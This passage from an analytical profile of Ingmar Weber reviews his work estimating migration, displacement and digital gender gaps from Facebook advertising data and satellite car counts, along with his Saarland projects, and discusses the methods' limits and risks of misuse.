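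Data2X, a United Nations Foundation initiative for better data about women, supported a website where Fatehkia, Kashyap and Weber publish current estimates. Weber also presented the gender gap research to the UN General Assembly by video. He dated the presentation to "last April" in the Saarland Informatics Campus' 2022 announcement of his move to Saarbrücken, *New Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI*, so he could have meant April 2021 or April 2022. The Assembly held a debate on digital connectivity on 27 April 2021, but the programme, the United Nations' *Digital cooperation and connectivity* (2021), lists Ahmed Elmagarmid, the executive director of the Qatar Computing Research Institute, and not Weber.

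Work with international agencies had become a large part of Weber's job in Doha. As research director for social computing from 2017, he led a team of 16 researchers and engineers, according to his profile at Data-Pop Alliance, which promotes the use of data for development. The Association for Computing Machinery, the largest society of computer scientists, named him one of 63 new Distinguished Members for 2021, according to Hamad Bin Khalifa University's *Qatar Computing Research Institute Scientist Named ACM Distinguished Member*.

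### Venezuelans abroad

The platform that coordinates the UN agencies and aid groups involved estimated that, by February 2019, 3.4 million people had left Venezuela for other countries in Latin America and the Caribbean. In 2018, Colombia tried to count the Venezuelans who had come there by staffing about a thousand registration posts for 61 days. Registration was voluntary, and people without papers had little reason to come forward.

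In *Monitoring of the Venezuelan exodus through Facebook's advertising platform*, Palotti, Adler and colleagues (2020) counted Venezuelan migrants through Facebook, which 70 per cent of Venezuelans used. Joao Palotti worked with Weber in Doha, and Natalia Adler was at UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The team looked for users aged 13 and over who had lived in Venezuela and now lived in one of 17 other countries, and found 3.2 million in January 2019. A UN-led platform's total for these countries was 2.7 million.

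The two sets of country figures had a correlation of 0.99. Most of that comes from the few countries that took in the most people. The rank correlation, which gives those countries no extra weight, was 0.79. Within Colombia, Facebook's figures matched the registration campaign's less closely, with a correlation of 0.57, or 0.71 for ranks. The capital, Bogotá, accounts for much of the difference. Facebook's estimate there was 490,000 Venezuelans, while the campaign registered 43,000. But Bogotá had only 59 registration posts, while the border department of Norte de Santander had 223 and registered 82,000 people. Facebook's number for Bogotá is probably more accurate, though nobody knows the true figure.

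Palotti and colleagues treated the raw count as the lower end of a range. For the upper end, they assumed that Venezuelans were as likely to use Facebook as the rest of the host country's population. If Facebook's count was 600,000 Venezuelans in a country where 60 per cent of the population used it, the upper figure would be a million. The 2017 study had suggested that migrants in Latin America use Facebook more than locals do, so the actual number should lie between the two.

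The raw count is a safe minimum only if Facebook labels people correctly. The label may, for instance, include Colombians who had worked in Venezuela and gone home. Around 15 March 2019, a few weeks after the team finished collecting data, Facebook changed how it assigned the label. The total fell from 3.2 million on 14 March to 2.4 million on 17 March, a drop too large and sudden to be explained by migration. The change took the supposed minimum from above the UN-led platform's January figure to below it.

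The distribution of Venezuelans across the 17 countries hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 before and after. The study is therefore much stronger on where people were, which aid agencies found hardest to establish, than on how many there were. In Brazil, about 75 per cent of the Venezuelans on Facebook lived in two border states, Roraima and Amazonas, but 12 per cent lived in São Paulo and 5 per cent in Rio de Janeiro. Facebook's tool could cover areas as small as a circle with a radius of one kilometre, so the team could map Venezuelans within Boa Vista, the capital of Roraima.

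Palotti and colleagues also used the migrants' phones to estimate how well off they were. iPhones are expensive, so richer countries have more of them. Across 15 host countries, the share of all Facebook users with Apple devices explained 87 per cent of the variation in income per head (adjusted R²). The team then applied the same formula to the share among Venezuelans in each country. By this estimate, Venezuelans were poorest in Brazil, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru, better off in Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Panama, and richest in Spain and the United States.

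Fifteen countries is a small sample, and a rule about the average incomes of whole nations may not hold for migrants within one country. A Venezuelan in Miami, for example, may own an iPhone because American phone contracts make it cheap. The team considered the dollar amounts "at best indicative", but trusted the division into three groups because other signs, such as the type of internet connection, produced the same grouping of countries.

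Agencies used the results. Rebeca Moreno Jimenez, lead data scientist at UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, said the agency had relied on the analysis in the Venezuelan crisis, where knowing how people were distributed helped it direct aid and protection. Adler said the map of Brazil had led UNICEF to extend its work beyond the border area and had been important for its campaigns against xenophobia, which used chatbots on Facebook. Weber quoted both in his 2025 talk. Moreno Jimenez's statement is the stronger evidence, because Adler co-wrote the paper, which also includes Adler's remarks. Neither said how many people the work had helped. UNHCR's data portal lists 3,841 downloads of an early version of the paper, *Real-Time Monitoring of the Venezuelan Exodus through Facebook's Advertising Platform* (2019).

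### Ukraine, and what the estimates can still do

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 created a need for daily displacement figures that included people who had fled within the country. Douglas Leasure of Oxford led a team of 15 that included Kashyap, Fatehkia and Weber. They released a preprint in 2022 and published "Nowcasting Daily Population Displacement in Ukraine through Social Media Advertising Data" in 2023.

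Leasure and colleagues combined daily estimates of the Facebook audience in each region of Ukraine with prewar population figures. For example, if a region had a million inhabitants and 400,000 Facebook users before the invasion, and has 300,000 users now, they would estimate that 750,000 inhabitants remain, assuming that people use Facebook as much as before. They estimated that 5.3 million people had left their home region for another part of Ukraine within three weeks of the invasion.

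Separate estimates by age and sex could show aid organisations where women and children had gathered, which Weber named as a main benefit of such data. But Facebook does not admit children under 13, so their number has to come from assumptions about the adults. A power cut or a destroyed phone mast also looks like an evacuation in the data, and anyone who fled to another town in the same region does not appear in the figures. During the fighting there was no census to check the estimates against. Weber later worked on the same problem using cars in satellite images.

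In June 2025 Weber was still recommending audience estimates, which by then covered three billion users of Facebook, Instagram and Messenger and remained free. He suggested using them to study population shifts, digital gender gaps and changes in people's interests, on any platform with targeted advertising. Data from other platforms have their own distortions. Bertè and colleagues found 4.6 million women aged 25 to 34 on LinkedIn in Italy, which has 3 million women of that age. The LinkedIn data still reproduced the known differences between northern and southern Italy.

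For researchers in 2026, the estimates are most useful for comparing places or groups on the same day, preferably large ones. *Facebook Ads as a Demographic Tool to Measure the Urban-Rural Divide* (Rama, Mejova and colleagues, 2020), which Weber co-wrote, showed that coverage is lowest and the data least stable in rural municipalities. Trends over several years are harder to measure because researchers must refit the correction each time Facebook changes its labels. Facebook also provides no past estimates, so researchers can use its data to estimate how many Venezuelans lived in a city before a crisis only if they collected the data at the time.

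## Saarland University since 2022: the professorship, satellite images and the risks of measuring people

In September 2022 Weber returned to Saarbrücken with an Alexander von Humboldt Professorship for AI, worth 5 million euros over five years. Germany's federal research ministry funds these professorships to attract leading scientists from abroad. The Humboldt Foundation's short profile of Weber lists 2023 as the year of the award, but its longer page, *Prof. Dr. Ingmar Weber*, lists 2022, with funding from 1 September of that year.

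Both pages give the same description of Weber's work, which the longer one attributes to his nominator. The description calls his migration figures more reliable than official statistics, a claim that does not appear in his own papers. Most of those papers use official statistics to correct the online data.

Weber calls his field societal computing and divides it into two parts. Computing of society uses computer methods to measure social phenomena, for example how many women and children have fled to a town. Computing for society uses them to help people, for example by showing an aid organisation where to send supplies. Most of his published work measures society. One exception is a 2024 randomised trial with Manuela Fritz and others, which tested whether social media could encourage Indonesian Facebook users to screen themselves for diabetes.

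In September 2023 Weber opened the Interdisciplinary Institute for Societal Computing with Daniela Braun, a political scientist at Saarland who studies European elections. Braun's projects include a collection of parties' European election programmes and a study of political trust and polarisation that uses automatically collected social media material. Saarland University described the institute as a virtual network of researchers from different departments, with a planned certificate for social scientists who learn computing and computer scientists who learn social science.

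### From cars to people

The Facebook estimates of displacement in Ukraine depended on working phone networks and on labels that the company does not explain. Satellite images avoid both problems. *Estimation of internal displacement in Ukraine from satellite-based car detections* (2024) counts cars in such images, because many Ukrainians fled by car. Marie-Christine Rufener, Ferda Ofli and Masoomali Fatehkia worked on the study in Doha, and Weber in Saarbrücken.

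The team chose 61 places, mainly the largest towns in each region and important border crossings. It collected archived images of them from the satellite company Maxar, taken between January 2019 and September 2022. Each pixel covers 30 to 50 centimetres of ground, so a car is roughly a dozen pixels long. A neural network detected the cars, and the team deleted any detections in rivers, fields or forests.

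In a 2025 talk, Weber showed an image in which a person had marked 56 cars. The software found 46 of them and made 2 false detections, so its precision was 96 per cent (46 ÷ 48) and its recall 82 per cent (46 ÷ 56). This was a favourable example. When Rufener and colleagues tested their detector on 3,000 images containing 19,000 cars, its precision was 56 per cent and its recall 30 per cent at the setting they used.

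The method can still measure a fall by half if the software finds only 30 of every 100 cars, provided it finds the same share before and after an invasion. The comparison becomes unreliable if that share changes between the two dates, and the team's own analysis suggests that it does. Other things being equal, images with half-metre pixels yielded about 85 per cent fewer cars per square kilometre than images with 30-centimetre pixels, and snow reduced the count by about 80 per cent. By that estimate of the pixel effect, a town with half-metre pixels in its 2019 images and 30-centimetre pixels in its 2022 images would seem to have over six times as many cars in 2022, even if the actual number had not changed. The team compared the same months in different years, which reduces the effect of snow but not of pixel size, and it left the effect on its population estimates to future research.

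To estimate population from car counts, Rufener and colleagues divided each city into one-kilometre squares. They compared the number of cars in each square in 2019 with the number of residents, taken from a population map by WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton. They then tried two rules. The per-square rule uses a separate number of people per car for each square. The city-wide rule fits one curve to all the squares, so squares with the same number of cars get the same population estimate. In an invented example, squares with 100 cars had 2,500 residents on average in 2019, and squares with no visible cars had 800.

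| Square | Residents, 2019 | Cars, 2019 | Cars, 2022 | Per-square estimate, 2022 | City-wide estimate, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing estate | 4,000 | 200 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Factories | 100 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Flats with garages | 3,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 800 |

The city-wide rule places people in the factory district who never lived there. The per-square rule avoids this but estimates that the flats are completely empty, although some residents have presumably stayed. It also assumes that half the cars always means half the people, which is wrong if families crowd into one car to flee or if those who stay hide their cars.

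The two rules can give very different estimates. For Mariupol in March 2022, the per-square rule gave a loss of more than 88 per cent of the population, and the city-wide rule gave 30 per cent. Rufener and colleagues treated the two estimates as lower and upper bounds, but both rules use the same car counts, so an error in the counts can shift both estimates in the same direction. For the western city of Ivano-Frankivsk, the estimated gains ranged from 157 to 623 per cent. Even the smallest would mean that the city's population had more than doubled, which is hard to believe.

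The overall pattern is more credible. Compared with 2019, car density fell by 90 per cent in the Donetsk region and 87 per cent in Dnipropetrovsk, and rose by about 400 per cent in Lviv. This fits the movement from east to west that surveys and the Facebook estimates had shown. But the largest rise, 773 per cent, was in Luhansk, in the far east. The team suggested that cars there might have been heading for Russia, though differences between the images seem at least as likely a reason.

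Phone data show the timing in more detail. Shibuya, Jones and Sekimoto (2024), in *Assessing internal displacement patterns in Ukraine*, used GPS records and found that Kyiv began to lose people about five weeks before the invasion, with a large drop in the second week after it began. Rufener and colleagues had too few images to make estimates more often than monthly, but their method did show differences within the city. The eastern side of Kyiv lost more people in March and had regained most of them by June, although the June images covered only part of the city.

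### Places without pictures

Rufener and colleagues collected 1,009 images, but only 534 were usable. The others were too cloudy or showed too little of the city. For 18 of the 61 places, the team made no estimate because it had no month to compare with the same month in 2019. Coverage improved once the war had begun, probably because customers then wanted pictures of the fighting. But the method also needs pictures from before the war, when there was little demand for images of Ukrainian car parks.

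Weber studied this problem worldwide with Till Koebe, a colleague at Saarland, and others. In *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025), they investigated biases in what the major groups of imaging satellites cover and whether all places on earth benefit equally from the images. Some unevenness is harmless, since few people need frequent images of an empty desert. But if coverage elsewhere follows demand, as it seems to have done in Ukraine, a country that has been peaceful may have few earlier images for comparison when a crisis begins.

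Rufener and colleagues reported that a newly ordered satellite image cost less than 1,000 dollars, down from over 10,000 a few years earlier. But cost is only one obstacle. According to HeiGIT's *Why access to satellite imagery continues to limit humanitarian aid and research*, access often depends on short-term agreements, which makes it hard to plan work over several years.

Theophilus Aidoo, Koebe and Weber have tried using cheaper satellite pictures. The company Planet photographs places daily, but each of its pixels is bigger than a car. Their program compares two pictures of the same car park to estimate which shows it fuller. Training the program doesn't require counting cars, because the day of the week serves as a rough label. Where shops close on Sundays, for instance, a Saturday picture should show the fuller car park. The program learns only relative fullness, so it could show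 that a hospital's car park is busier than usual but not how many people are in the hospital. It is also of little use where people travel on foot or where clouds cover the sky for months.

### Asking people as well as tracking them

Two of Weber's studies from 2025 combine computer methods with surveys. In the first, *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) asked whether TikTok's records could reveal behavioural addiction to the platform. The European Union's Digital Services Act lists behavioural addiction among the risks that large platforms must assess.

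Yang and colleagues asked 1,590 TikTok users in Europe and the United States six questions, adapted from a scale for Facebook addiction, on matters such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of life. They classed people as "highly likely addicted" if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on four or more questions, or if they agreed that they were addicted. This group made up 27 per cent of the sample and 39 per cent of those aged 18 to 24. The threshold is fairly low, since four scores of 3 are enough. The participants were regular TikTok users recruited through a website for paid surveys, so the figures are not estimates for the general population.

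European law lets users request their own data from a platform. The team paid participants to do this and donate the results, and 107 of them supplied usable viewing histories covering at least 90 days. Participants classed as highly likely to be addicted spent more time watching and came back more often during the day. Yet a program that tried to identify them from such records reached an F1 score of only about 0.55. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect program scores 1. If 27 per cent of people are in the group, a program that flags everyone scores 0.43.

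The weak result makes sense because addiction means harm from a compulsion, and a viewing history shows hours but not lost sleep or failed exams. A regulator who looked only at viewing time would label many people who simply like TikTok as addicted and miss others whom it harms. The study had 107 donors, all willing to hand over their data for money, so a larger study might find a somewhat different score.

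*Exploring LLMs for Automated Generation and Adaptation of Questionnaires*, from the same year, tested whether large language models could help write surveys. The researchers had models generate a questionnaire on political trust and try it out on simulated respondents, a step that normally requires real people. They used 238 survey participants and 13 experts to evaluate the results. The models wrote relevant and specific questions but were poor at finding the faults in a draft. Newer models may do better, but the finding suggests it is sensible to have a model write the first draft and people test it.

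In January 2026 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a leading society of AI researchers, inducted Weber as a Fellow. The Saarland Informatics Campus reports in *Ingmar Weber is a Fellow* that he was chosen for his contributions to AI for social good and to the use of AI in computational social science. Only about ten German researchers had received the title.

### SOUNDS

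Weber's largest project at Saarland is the Societal Observatory Using Novel Data Sources (SOUNDS), which he leads with Braun. The state of Saarland is paying 29 million euros for it, nearly six times the value of the Humboldt Professorship. *Project analysing society and the economy with new data sources garners millions* (Saarland Informatics Campus, 2025) announced the grant on 22 August. The project began in July 2025, and its funding runs until August 2032. The money will also pay for new professorships and a graduate school.

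The announcement compares the planned tools to telescopes and calls them "socioscopes", a word Weber had used ten years earlier in the title of his book on Twitter. Saarland University's *Have you heard of … SOUNDS?* (2026) instead compares them to a weather service and promises an "early warning system for society" that would detect when a debate turns to hatred or trust in institutions falls. It also acknowledges that nobody can forecast disinformation or polarisation the way they forecast the weather. A warning system needs a record of signalling events in advance, but Weber's earlier barometer of Egyptian politics rose during violence rather than before it.

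The first results are more modest and more practical. Saarland University's *Satellite images and online reviews* (2026) describes three of over a dozen projects:

- Angela Nyangate John detects replanted forest in satellite images about a year after planting, instead of the usual five. In a test area in Kenya, the method found 94 per cent of the sites where forest later grew, against 47 per cent for a standard method. These figures are recall. The announcement leaves out precision, so it is unclear how often the method reports new forest where none grows.
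- Aidoo and Koebe are applying their work on car parks to whole regions, which could show a city where it has too few parking spaces and where they stand empty.
- Ethel Mensah analysed 1.2 million Google reviews of swimming pools. About 40 per cent mention encounters with other visitors, and around 2 per cent of those describe people by origin, ethnicity, culture or religion. That is close to 10,000 reviews, and the share is rising. Mensah is still investigating whether the rise has to do with local politics.

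The swimming pool study comes closest to the promised warning system. Like all such data, its reviews have selection bias, because people who write reviews differ from people who swim. A growing share of such remarks could reflect more hostility, or only a change in which visitors write reviews.

SOUNDS held its public launch on 2 September 2026, with a workshop for local businesses and the city and other workshops on founding companies. The state expects its funding to lead to jobs and new firms. The uses proposed in the original announcement include showing a furniture company how full its competitors' car parks are and showing shopkeepers in Saarbrücken whether their special offers attract customers from as far away as the Frankfurt area.

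### Who gains from the count

Weber has spoken openly about the dangers of his own methods. His main example in the 2025 talk was the German census of 1933. The Nazi government announced it within months of taking power, partly to identify Jews, Roma and other minorities, and IBM's punch cards made the answers quick to tabulate. According to his slides, the number of identified Jews rose from 500,000 to 2 million once officials counted ancestry. That claim is doubtful, because officials asked about religion in the 1933 census and did not ask about Jewish grandparents until the 1939 census. His warning still holds, since the state did use population data to persecute the people it had counted.

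He then asked whether researchers could map the Rohingya, a Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army has driven from their homes, or Mexicans in the United States. His 2017 Facebook study had already estimated the number of Mexicans by state, age and sex, and the later study of Venezuelans mapped them within a single Brazilian city. Unlike census forms, these maps contain no names, but nobody needs names to raid or attack a neighbourhood. Facebook's minimum of 1,000 users per estimate protects a single family far better than a district where thousands of migrants live.

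Another slide showed the question of who benefits from migration data under the words "Fortress Europe", with a link to a job advertisement from Frontex, the EU's border agency. Border police can decide where to look using the same map that UNICEF uses to decide where to send help. Rufener and colleagues acknowledged this risk and put their trust in partnerships between universities and humanitarian organisations. These partnerships govern what Weber's own team does with its results, but they cannot bind anyone else. The team has published its code, so a government with its own satellite images could use it without asking.

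SOUNDS differs in who benefits, because some of its intended users are companies. Counting cars in a competitor's car park harms nobody in particular, but finding out where a shop's customers live is more sensitive, especially as the announcement lists smartphone location data as a possible source. Weber said in the same announcement that the team must check its sources carefully for violations of data protection law. This check is necessary, but the law mainly protects identifiable individuals, while his examples of the Rohingya and of migrants in Europe concern harm to groups.

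He is blunter about social media. He said that the US election campaign had shown many people that social networks "pose a major threat to Western democracies", because their algorithms amplify extreme statements and spread false news. His research does not yet establish this. The Egyptian studies measured how far two camps had separated on Twitter, and the TikTok study examined how much people watch. None of these studies tested how algorithms affect people's politics. SOUNDS is intended to investigate whether decentralised platforms such as Bluesky are less vulnerable, which would be a more direct test.

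In a 2025 seminar, Weber presented language models both as tools for analysing political debate and as the basis for chatbots that give voting advice, according to Saarland University's *Research Seminar by Prof. Ingmar Weber* (2025).

His remarks on AI risk and regulation are more general. *Ten Years after ImageNet* (Chawla, Nakov and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field that Weber co-wrote with nine others, warned that a few large companies control the talent, computing power and data, which could produce an "extreme AI divide". It also warned that disappointment over projects such as self-driving cars might bring on another AI winter, a period in which interest and funding collapse, but none has come. The concern about inequality fits Weber's work on the digital gender gap, and he writes on his website that unequal access to technology worsens existing inequalities of power.

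In the 2025 talk he argued that computer scientists must work with other disciplines to develop, deploy and regulate AI responsibly. He said that computer scientists think in numbers and social scientists think in people. His hate speech research only partly supports this argument, because classifiers trained on data from the 2017 study were racially biased even though a sociologist led the study.
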